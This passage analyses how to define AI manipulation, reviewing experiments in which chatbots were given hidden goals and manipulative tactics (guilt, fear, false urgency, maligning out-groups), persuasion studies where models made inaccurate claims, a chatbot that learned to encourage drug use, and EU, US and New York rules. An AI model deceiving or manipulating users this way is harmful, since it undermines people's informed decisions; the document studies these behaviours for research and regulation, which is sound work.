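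An effect theorist holds that manipulation doesn't require a mind, so nothing important changed in March. From January to June, the clock led people into choices they would not endorse. The theorist can therefore take the early users seriously, but must also count the forgotten clock, and any honest mistake with the same effect, as manipulation.

On a functional account, the clock's function depends on why it is on the page. The tested clock is there because it raises renewals, while the forgotten clock is there by accident. If the software later compared pages with and without the forgotten clock and kept it because it raised renewals, that clock would acquire the same function. Thormann uses a similar idea, in which a state has a job if it exists because doing that job was useful in training. Klenk's reading is also functional, and in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* he argues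 that "intention-like states, such as aims" are enough for software to count as manipulative.

As with Klenk's indifference test, the accurate information (a) could be on the page for the same reason as the clock. To tell them apart, the company would have to find out how the clock raises renewals, for example by showing it to another group of users with a note that the price will stay the same. If renewals fell back to 20%, the clock had raised them by misleading people. An accurate page would pass this kind of check because there would be no false belief to correct.

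With that addition, the functional account handles the photo company best. It covers the users who renewed in January without treating every accident as manipulation. It is also compatible with the intent theorist's point about March, since Klenk allows for more than one layer of manipulation: the people who run the software can use it as their own means of influence. On this account, the page was manipulative from January, and the managers also began manipulating users when they decided to keep it.

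## Whether manipulative methods and behaviour change go together

Suppose a second company copies the photo company's false countdown (c) and its customers ignore it. The renewal rate is 20% with or without the countdown. Researchers who test chatbots for manipulation have to decide whether a company like this has manipulated anyone before they know what to count.

### Failed attempts

Noggle's distinction between acting manipulatively and manipulating someone removes much of the disagreement. The second company acted manipulatively but manipulated nobody.

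For someone checking a product before release, attempted manipulation is often more useful to examine than successful manipulation, because the product may not have any users yet. Success also depends on how alert or tired the audience is.

Success can also be hard to recognise when a conversation mixes honest and manipulative parts, as with the fitness coach who cites good evidence while shaming clients. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer about a useful search feature, then adds that her family would be heartbroken to lose their pictures. If she finds the second remark silly but renews because of the search feature, anyone counting renewals would still record a success.

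### Harm from the method and harm from the outcome

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study from March 2026, builds on El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between harm from the process of influence and harm from its outcome. The researchers say manipulation always causes process harm, because it tries to undermine a person's ability to decide for herself. It causes outcome harm only if it changes what she believes or does in a way that is bad for her.

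On this view, the ignored countdown caused process harm but no outcome harm. The original countdown caused both kinds of harm to customers who paid for storage they didn't need, but only process harm to a customer who would have regretted leaving.

It is a little odd to say that the clock harmed a customer who never looked at it. "Wronged" might be a better word, though even that is doubtful if she never saw the page. But the researchers also have a practical reason for counting attempts, since developers can observe what a model says before they release it. The study tests whether manipulative language reliably leads to changes in belief. If it does, developers could use it as an early warning of outcome harm.

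### How the DeepMind study worked

The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. They then learned more about the topic in one of three ways, chosen at random:

- Some chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics (explicit steering).
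- Some chatted with the same model, which had a hidden goal but no instruction to use those tactics. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation (non-explicit steering).
- The control group turned over a set of information cards and did not talk to a chatbot.

The cards also favoured one side, so nobody received a balanced account. Each chat lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards participants gave their view again and made two choices they believed were real.

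In the policy experiments, people discussed questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus payment ($3 in the United States) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a further real dollar on their chosen split. In the health experiments, they compared two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. They could ask to consult a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

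A view counted as "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side the chatbot or cards favoured. It counted as "strengthened" if the person started out neutral or already leaning that way and moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale.

### What changed and what did not

The table gives the percentage of people who showed each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. The belief rows include only people whose starting view made that outcome possible. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two chatbot groups.

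| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot, non-explicit steering | Chatbot, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49%* |
| Finance: view flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
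| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59%* |
| Health: view flipped | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Both chatbots were clearly better than the cards at changing views on policy and finance. On health, the chatbot without explicit steering was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening views. Effects on behaviour were smaller. The chatbots got more people to sign petitions and to stake their bonus, but the differences in donations, requests for advice and supplement trials could easily have been due to chance.

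The researchers then used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics, or "cues", in the policy conversations. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the chatbot's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% without it.

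The chatbot instructed to manipulate gave manipulative responses more than three times as often as the other chatbot, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two. Across all three domains, nine of the twelve comparisons showed no significant difference. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* concludes that using more manipulative cues does not necessarily make manipulation more successful, and that developers should measure the frequency of these cues separately from their success.

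The cues may still have had an effect. The explicitly steered chatbot did better on all twelve outcomes, although for donations the gap was less than a tenth of a percentage point. The twelve results are not independent, since the same people supplied several of them. For flipped policy views, the gap was about three and a half points, and a rough calculation from the counts gives a margin of error of six points either way. The true effect could be zero, or it could be nearly ten points, which would matter a good deal in an election.

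The other chatbot also used manipulative cues, in 8.8% of its responses. If cues occurred independently across responses, about 37% of its five-response conversations would contain at least one, compared with about 84% under explicit steering. These figures are only illustrative, because cues probably cluster in some conversations. Still, the experiment compared more manipulation with less and had no chatbot group without any.

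### Fear, guilt and blame

The researchers also checked whether people changed more in conversations that contained a particular cue. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the direction the chatbot was pushing. Maligning an out-group and making people doubt their surroundings, for example by questioning whether they could trust the news, were associated with more change in belief.

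One explanation is that fear and guilt put people off. But the chatbot may also have used them mainly on people who were already resisting, in which case they would correlate with failure without causing it. Similarly, someone who already distrusts the media may both prompt remarks about dishonest journalists and be easier to persuade. The researchers didn't assign the individual cues at random, so the study can't separate these explanations. They also tested many correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, so a few may be flukes.

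Identifying the cues was difficult too. The model that rated the responses was about 95% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled, but on borderline cases it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Experts agreed with the model slightly more than with lay raters, but both rates were close to chance. The low agreement may be due as much to the concept as to the model, since people who disagree about how much fear is appropriate will also disagree about which warnings are fearmongering.

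### Why the outcome measure is called "persuasive efficacy"

The researchers call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy". They explain in a footnote that they avoided "manipulative efficacy" because the changes may have come from persuasive as well as manipulative cues. A participant who moved her money to the steady fund may have responded to a false warning, a sensible point about risk, or both. Her case resembles that of the customer with the search feature, and the study includes thousands of similar conversations.

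The comparison with the cards has a similar problem, because people could ask the chatbot questions, whereas the cards were the same for everyone. The researchers suggest that asking questions helped people engage with the technical side of the investment task, which would explain the large effects in finance without any manipulation. In health, the chatbot's conversations were unusually weak, and participants rated it as less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the other chatbots. The health cards were also unusually effective, perhaps because people found their focus-group reviews more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

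Both chatbots also had a hidden goal. If influence is manipulative because it is hidden, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue, the study compared two manipulative chatbots, and similar results are not very surprising. No chatbot in the study openly announced its goal, and none simply tried to help people decide. The researchers simulated conversations with a chatbot that tried to help, using a language model as the user, and found cues in only 1.9% of responses, but simulated users can't show how real people's beliefs would have been affected.

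The study rated manipulative cues only in the policy domain, where explicit steering made no significant difference to outcomes. Explicit steering sometimes did make a significant difference in finance and health, so manipulative methods and changed beliefs could be more strongly linked in those domains.

Finally, the researchers did not show that the outcomes were bad for anyone. For ethical reasons, they did not try to cause real harm, and they used a lower threshold than the "significant harm" in the EU's AI Act. The investment funds were imaginary, so nobody lost money by preferring one to another, and some participants may have ended up with a more sensible view. Participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a link between method and outcome in one country may not hold in another.

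### Political persuasion by the fact

Two sets of experiments on political persuasion from 2025 help explain how a chatbot can change minds without relying much on guilt or fear. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had tens of thousands of British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

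The average version of the chatbot moved people by 9.4 points. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features they tested would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start.

They also compared conversations to a 200-word persuasive message. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading its message, and talking to the larger GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. This suggests that some of the gap between DeepMind's chatbots and its cards may have come from conversation. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

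Hackenburg and colleagues also assigned the models different strategies at random, so their results are better evidence about methods than DeepMind's correlations. Giving people plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving them by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values (moral reframing) and drawing out people's own experiences (deep canvassing) did worse than this basic instruction. Adapting the conversation to what the model knew about the person added less than half a point on average.

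Across the strategies, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This does not prove that the claims caused the increase, because the researchers randomised the strategies and not the number of claims. But a causal effect is plausible, because models that used more facts were also more persuasive in several separate comparisons.

#### Whether the facts were true

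Even if these chatbots persuaded people with facts, it is less clear that they used rational persuasion, because some of their claims were inaccurate. The researchers had an AI system with web search check more than 466,000 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. However, the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions overall, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

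The false claims may have been a by-product. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it persuaded people no better than it did under the ordinary instruction to use facts. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims were more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. David Rand, who worked on both sets of experiments, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The Llama test was fairly weak, though, because the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

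Under a definition based on method, a false claim can be manipulative even if it persuades no better than a true one. El-Sayed and colleagues, for example, count misrepresenting information as one of the marks of manipulation. The pace of the claims also matters. When instructed to use facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. That is about one every 20 seconds in a nine-minute conversation, and nine or ten of them would be inaccurate. Few people could properly weigh reasons that quickly, so it is doubtful whether this is rational persuasion. Even if every claim were true, a listener might give in because she had no time to think of an answer. The number of claims and their accuracy do not show whether this happened.

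#### Persuasion about candidates

The second set of experiments, by Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly matched each with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The chatbots had instructions to be respectful, acknowledge people's views and stick to facts.

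In the United States, people who already favoured the chatbot's candidate came to favour them slightly more, and the effect was larger on people who opposed the candidate. The results in the other two countries were similar. Discussion of policy and evidence persuaded people more than discussion of the candidates' personalities. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims than the others, despite the instructions.

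These participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so its aim did not have to be hidden to change their political attitudes. If manipulation has to be hidden, these conversations would probably count as persuasion, at least where the facts were right. But people who know that a chatbot is arguing for a candidate may not know which of its claims are false, so part of its method can be deceptive even when its aim is open.

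### Predicting who will change their mind

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for advice than to debate national policy with it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied 1,035 people in Britain and the United States who asked GPT-4o everyday questions, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. Some versions of the chatbot had no hidden aim. Others had a set of manipulative tactics and a hidden aim, which could be harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, or beneficial. Some of these also used the person's profile. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

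The researchers then applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. The tactics these methods detected did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Language models that predicted the movement directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 between predicted and actual changes. Correlations in that range explain only 9% to 25% of the variation in belief change. Some models also consistently overestimated the changes, while others consistently underestimated them.

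This agrees with the DeepMind finding that detecting manipulative tactics is a poor way to predict their effect. But the comparison measured only the size of the change, not its direction. If a clumsy guilt trip moved one person ten points away from the chatbot's position, and a skilful one moved another person ten points towards it, both would count as a change of ten. The tactics could therefore have had effects that this measure does not show.

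The hidden aim and the tactics were also combined, so a comparison with the ordinary chatbot cannot show which of them made a difference. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues that partly separated them. In financial and emotional decisions, a chatbot with only a hidden aim was nearly as effective at steering people towards harmful options as one that also had explicit psychological strategies. The results for DeepMind's two chatbots were similarly close.

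### Exposing the manipulation as it happens

Another experiment varied what people knew about the influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Half of the conditions used an ordinary chat. The other half used an interface called DISARM, which warned people that the chatbot could be manipulative, labelled its tactics as they appeared and explained what hidden aim they might serve. People who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim.

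This result could support Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's argument that people can discount an influence once they know about it. In interviews about an early version of the interface, one person said the labels made sense of a feeling that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". Yet the warnings did not remove the whole effect, so some influence apparently persisted even after people were told about it.

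The size of the reduction doesn't show that hiddenness made the chatbot effective. DISARM also showed people warnings that the chatbot had an ulterior motive, along with a description of the possible harm, which would make most of us cautious about any adviser. The experiment did not test the same warnings on an honest chatbot. If the warnings had also reduced that chatbot's influence by 78%, the interface would be making people more distrustful in general rather than better at resisting manipulation.

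The experiment also illustrates the dispute about failed attempts. The chatbot had the same aim and instructions in both groups. If manipulation requires success, the chatbot manipulated far fewer people when the warnings were on, but its attempts were no less manipulative. A company could not reasonably call its chatbot honest just because someone else's warning system worked well.

### What these results can decide

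The experiments suggest that neither the use of manipulative methods nor the amount of behaviour change is a good proxy for the other. Removing every guilt trip from a chatbot may leave its influence on voters almost unchanged, and a chatbot that changes few minds may still frighten and shame people in nearly a third of its responses.

They also make it harder to treat the size of a change as the degree of manipulation. By that standard, Gemini 3 Pro was far more manipulative about investments than about supplements, although its instructions were similar. The health cards would count as more manipulative than the chatbot without explicit steering, because they strengthened more people's views. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a model that gave people evidence would count as more manipulative than one that used emotional stories and was less persuasive. An effect theorist can accept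 all of this, but only by using the word "manipulative" very differently from most people.

These findings have little bearing on more careful effect-based definitions. Tarsney's, for example, depends on whether people would endorse their choices after informed reflection, which none of these researchers measured. A belief that moves from 40 to 75 might be a mistake or an improvement.

The data cannot show that a method-based definition is correct either. Experiments can test whether fear and guilt change people's minds, but not whether a failed guilt trip should be called "manipulative". Even if researchers had found that every manipulative cue worked perfectly, using a cue would still be different from succeeding with it.

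### An experiment that would separate method from effect

A better test would hold the goal, the facts and the amount of conversation fixed, and vary only the method. The photo company could run one with a chatbot that talks to customers before their renewal date, using five random groups:

| Group | What the chatbot is trying to do | What it adds to the facts | What customers know about its aim |
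|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help customers decide | Neutral remarks | They know it |
| 2 | Get renewals | Neutral remarks | They know it |
| 3 | Get renewals | Neutral remarks | They don't know it |
| 4 | Get renewals | A false deadline and a guilt trip | They know it |
| 5 | Get renewals | A false deadline and a guilt trip | They don't know it |

Every chatbot would draw on the same checked list of facts and use the same number of them in each conversation. The researchers would write the extra remarks in advance and fix the points where they appear. This would prevent the chatbot from using guilt trips only on customers who were already resisting, a possibility that is the main weakness of the existing correlations. Comparing groups 2 and 4, or 3 and 5, would show the effect of adding the manipulative remarks, and comparing groups 2 and 3, or 4 and 5, would show the effect of hiding the aim.

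To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in renewals from 30% to 35%, the company would need about 1,400 customers in each group, or 7,000 in all, which is fewer than DeepMind recruited.

A week later, everyone would take a version of Tarsney's test. They would receive full information, including that there was no deadline, and could reverse their decision without penalty. Some might cancel only because they were annoyed at the lie, so the researchers should correct the facts first, record the decision, and explain the trick afterwards.

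Suppose 30% of customers renew in both group 3 and group 5, but after the correction a tenth of those who renewed in group 3 change their minds, compared with almost half in group 5. Renewal counts would show no difference between the two methods, but Tarsney's definition would pick out the one used in group 5. If the same share changed their minds in both groups, his definition would not separate the methods either. A critic of the false deadline would then have to object to the deadline itself, and counting renewals or regrets could not settle whether that objection was right.

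## How laws and company policies combine purpose, method and effect

A regulator usually has to judge a false deadline without a controlled experiment. Lawmakers have mostly written rules that combine purpose, method and effect. These rules differ in what an investigator must prove, so one law can ban the photo company's countdown while another allows it.

### The EU AI Act, condition by condition

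The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists a few banned practices in *Article 5*. People often describe the first of these, Article 5(1)(a), as a ban on manipulative AI. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers selling, supplying or using an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

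- The system uses subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- It has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group.
- It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to other people.

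The first condition is about method, although "purposefully" also suggests a purpose. The second accepts either a purpose or an effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and systems intended to modify behaviour. Amendments from the European Parliament led the Act to also cover manipulative and deceptive techniques, and cases where the change in behaviour was an unintended "effect".

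The third condition concerns both how the influence works and how it affects the person's thinking. The fourth is the counterfactual effect that an A/B test estimates, and the fifth concerns the outcome.

If "purposefully" meant that somebody must have planned the manipulation, an unplanned technique would fail the first condition, and it would hardly matter that an unintended effect satisfies the second. The 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* avoid this result by accepting that a system can use manipulative techniques without its provider intending it, for example because it learned them in training. *Recital 29*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, adds that the significant harm need not be intentional. It makes some allowance for companies when the distortion comes from outside factors that they could not reasonably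 foresee or control.

On this reading, software that learned in January to show a false clock could break the rule that month, even though no manager found out until March. An investigator would not need the tests that researchers have proposed for intent in software.

The more natural reading of the fourth condition is that a system must be liable to change people's decisions in this way, even if it has not yet done so. The wording looks like a success condition, but the ban also covers harm that is only "reasonably likely" and putting a system on the market, which can happen before anyone has used it. It would be strange if regulators had to wait until someone had been harmed. A test showing that every user ignored the clock would still help the company, because it would suggest that harm was unlikely.

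### Three of the photo company's designs

A countdown that a programmer wrote by hand is not an AI system, so the Act would not apply to it. Suppose instead that a language model builds each user's renewal page and a year's storage costs $40.

| Condition | (a) Accurate information | (c) False countdown | (d) Tiring cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | No | Yes, deceptive | Doubtful, since users can see the obstacles |
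| Objective or effect of distorting behaviour | No | Yes | Arguably |
| Impaired ability to make an informed decision | No, improved | Yes | Doubtful, since users know what they want |
| Decision not otherwise taken | Yes, for about 100 users | Yes, for at least 100 users | Yes, for about 100 users |
| Significant harm | No | Probably not | Probably not |

The accurate page meets only the fourth condition, the one closest to "successful behaviour change". The tiring cancellation process fits the rule poorly because the rule is about informed decisions, and a user who gives up on the fourth page may be well informed.

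The countdown meets every condition except, probably, the last. Recital 29 describes significant harms as "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on physical or psychological health or financial interests, and a $40 loss is unlikely to qualify. With a million users and the same ten-point effect, the clock would bring in $4 million a year from 100,000 people, but each would lose only $40. The article mentions harm to groups, and the recital says that harm can build up over time, so a regulator could try to add up the losses, though it is far from clear that this would succeed.

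If a chatbot used the same clock to sell a high-interest loan to someone already in debt, the harm could easily be significant. The deception would be the same, but only the loan seller would be likely to break the rule. The harm condition is therefore best used to reserve very large fines for serious cases. If it were part of the definition of manipulation, whether a tactic counted as manipulative would depend on the price of the product. *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a guide to the Act, similarly warns that the label "manipulative AI" makes the ban seem to cover most of the modern consumer internet.

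### Lawful persuasion and harmless tricks

The Commission's guidelines contrast banned manipulation with "lawful persuasion", which is transparent and respects individual autonomy. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the guidelines could suggest that unconscious manipulation is permitted if nobody intends harm, for example when it benefits the user or improves the service.

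A company can break Article 5(1)(a) without intending harm, but a trick falls outside the ban if it is unlikely to cause significant harm. The exercise app's lie to the would-be runner was not transparent, so it was not lawful persuasion in the guidelines' sense, but it did him good, so it would not break this rule. A good deal of influence is neither approved by the guidelines nor banned by the Act. Tarsney's definition would also exclude the app's lie, but it would include the $40 countdown, which leads people slightly astray.

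Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, notes that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, added prohibitions to Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026 and that the 2025 guidelines do not cover. One of the new prohibitions concerns AI-generated sexual material depicting children.

### Trickery and pressure in European consumer law

A design that Article 5 does not prohibit may still break consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to all traders, whether or not they use AI. It divides unfair practices mainly into misleading and aggressive ones, which is close to the philosophers' distinction between trickery and pressure.

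The false countdown is misleading, and the directive's list of practices that are always unfair includes falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time, "in order to elicit an immediate decision". This item mentions a purpose, but that should not be hard to prove, because a false deadline has few other uses. For practices that are not on the list, the usual test is whether they are likely to make the average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, so nobody has to show that an actual customer did.

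The tiring cancellation process is more likely to count as an aggressive practice. Courts consider, among other factors, whether a trader has put burdensome or disproportionate barriers in the way of a consumer who wants to end a contract. This covers a user who was well informed but ran out of patience.

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, comes closer to using manipulation as a general term. Its Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise distort or impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". It mainly targets dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices by deceiving, pressuring or obstructing them. The article also lets the European Commission issue guidance on practices such as making a service harder to leave than to join. The ban does not require significant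 harm or proof of what the designer intended.

However, the article covers only online platforms and excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A private photo storage service probably doesn't qualify as an online platform, because it does not spread users' pictures to the public.

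### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to close this gap. The act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add new rules on dark patterns, addictive design and other digital practices. It is not yet law because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to take positions. The rules would apply a year after the regulation entered into force.

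Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The definition of manipulation therefore matters less, because an investigator who shows that a cancellation process is likely to have this distorting effect would not have to classify it as manipulation, pressure or obstruction. The accurate page should be safe, because the 2005 directive uses "materially distort" to mean appreciably impairing a consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and the AI Act uses almost the same words.

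The proposal also covers renewals, because it treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). The law can therefore protect a user's decision to stay with a service they would otherwise have left.

Besides the general rule, the proposal would blacklist some deceptive designs as unfair in all circumstances. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) mentions false claims that a product is almost sold out as one practice the proposal would ban. The Commission could add to the blacklist without a new law and, in some cross-border cases, fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

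The proposal seems to leave a gap around targeted advertising. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The proposed article covers only advertising that is based on sensitive categories of data, such as health, or aimed at people the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. It might therefore cover the psychiatrist's advertisements for people suspected of having depression, but not advertisements aimed at people who seem lonely or short of money. Those might still break the general rules on unfair practices, but this would be harder to prove than a breach of a specific ban.

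### Deception without intent

US consumer law also covers false deadlines. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and if the misleading point is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was actually misled.

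The clock that the photo company forgot about after cancelling its price rise would therefore be deceptive, even though nobody meant to mislead anyone. So would the second company's clock, which every customer ignored, if it was likely to mislead reasonable people. Like Tarsney's definition, the test depends on what a practice tends to do, but it covers only false or misleading impressions, not everything that leads people astray. An accurate message that plays on departing users' guilt would probably not count as deceptive.

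A rule meant mainly to stop a practice or refund customers can reasonably leave out intent, since users lose the same $40 whether the company was dishonest or careless. Criminal fraud, for which a person may go to prison, does require intent.

Deception law does not easily cover a tiring but honest cancellation process. A more specific US law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, requires online sellers to provide simple ways to stop recurring charges. The Federal Trade Commission relied on it in the Amazon Prime case. A court applying this rule can examine how hard it is to cancel without deciding whether the difficulty manipulated or coerced anyone.

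State governments are now applying consumer protection law to chatbots. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot broke these laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press).

### Market manipulation

Countries can also treat intent differently within one field. Carroll, Chan and colleagues report that US law requires intent for market manipulation and UK law does not. This difference matters for trading software that learns.

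A trader can push up a share price by placing large buy orders, which make demand look strong, and cancelling them before anyone accepts. If a program learned this trick by trial and error because its developers rewarded it only for profit, a prosecutor who had to prove intent would need to show that a person intended to manipulate the price, or argue that the program did. The orders alone could be enough to violate a rule against sending misleading signals to the market.

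Still, the same orders can be innocent, because traders often cancel orders when the price has moved. A rule that ignored intent completely might punish these ordinary cancellations. Intent is therefore more useful in a legal test when honest and dishonest conduct look alike.

### New York's list of chatbot features

New York has taken a more specific approach to chatbots for young people. The state's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on 28 October 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) sets out twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" that a company may not offer to anyone under 18, or to anyone whose age it has not checked. They include:

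- suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or experiences human emotions
- stating or implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- raising the user's emotions without being asked
- using personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
- encouraging the user to keep secrets, withdraw from other people or avoid professional help
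- increasing engagement at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails

Most items on the list are methods. The engagement rule is closer to a rule about purpose, while the item on promoting or facilitating self-harm concerns the danger of the content. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation without proving that a feature changed anyone's behaviour. The law defines "deceptive as to minors" by a "capacity or tendency to deceive", so deception requires neither intent to deceive nor success.

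A company therefore could not defend an emotional appeal to a fifteen-year-old by citing DeepMind's experiments to show that such appeals rarely work.

However, the list also covers some harmless behaviour. A tutoring chatbot that remembers from last week that a pupil has dyslexia would probably be using forbidden information about her. If it told a discouraged pupil "I think you'll enjoy the next chapter", this could count as a personal opinion. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which objected to an earlier version of the bill, argued that the bill would cover educational and research tools that benefit minors every day.

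The list also has gaps. The law exempts a chatbot that only provides customer service and cannot talk about anything else. The photo company could therefore legally build a cancellation chatbot that tells a fifteen-year-old how sad it is to see her go, while an ordinary tutoring chatbot could not say the same thing when she closes her account.

The first draft, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), banned chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me" and covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. The final text drops the ban on pronouns but covers any flattery. The draft also let injured users sue. If a user did something self-destructive that a chatbot had encouraged, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the company could show otherwise. Only the attorney general can enforce the final version, so the difficulty of showing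 what caused one person's decision matters less, although the attorney general would still face it when seeking damages.

### Company thresholds and rules for models

AI companies use the word "manipulation" in two kinds of documents. Some set a level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, and others describe how a model should behave in conversation.

Google DeepMind's threshold belongs to the first kind. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google's September 2025 definition of harmful manipulation, which concerns models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) describes the risk as the misuse of models with high manipulative capabilities in ways that could reasonably result in large-scale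 harm. If a model reaches the "Critical Capability Level" for this risk, Google DeepMind must show that its safeguards reduce the danger to an acceptable level before releasing the model widely.

The 2025 definition comes close to defining manipulation by the size of its effect. It refers to "manipulative capabilities" but describes them as changing beliefs and behaviour, which an honest and very persuasive model could also do. It covers purpose through the idea of misuse and harm through the requirement of scale, but does not specify a method. This is reasonable for a warning threshold, since a government assessing threats would care that a model could win over millions of voters, even if it did so with facts. That ability would be a poor reason to call a particular conversation manipulative.

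The threshold also leaves out cases with no threat actor, because the framework defines misuse as threat actors using a model to cause harm. One such case is the chatbot that learned by itself to encourage vulnerable users to take drugs. The framework deals separately with models that pursue harmful aims of their own, but that part focuses on abilities such as stealth and AI research, not on manipulating ordinary users.

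Google DeepMind (2026) calls the manipulation threshold exploratory. It measures both efficacy, meaning how far a model changes people's minds, and propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative tactics. Efficacy is more relevant to the threshold, while propensity is more useful for deciding how a chatbot should behave.

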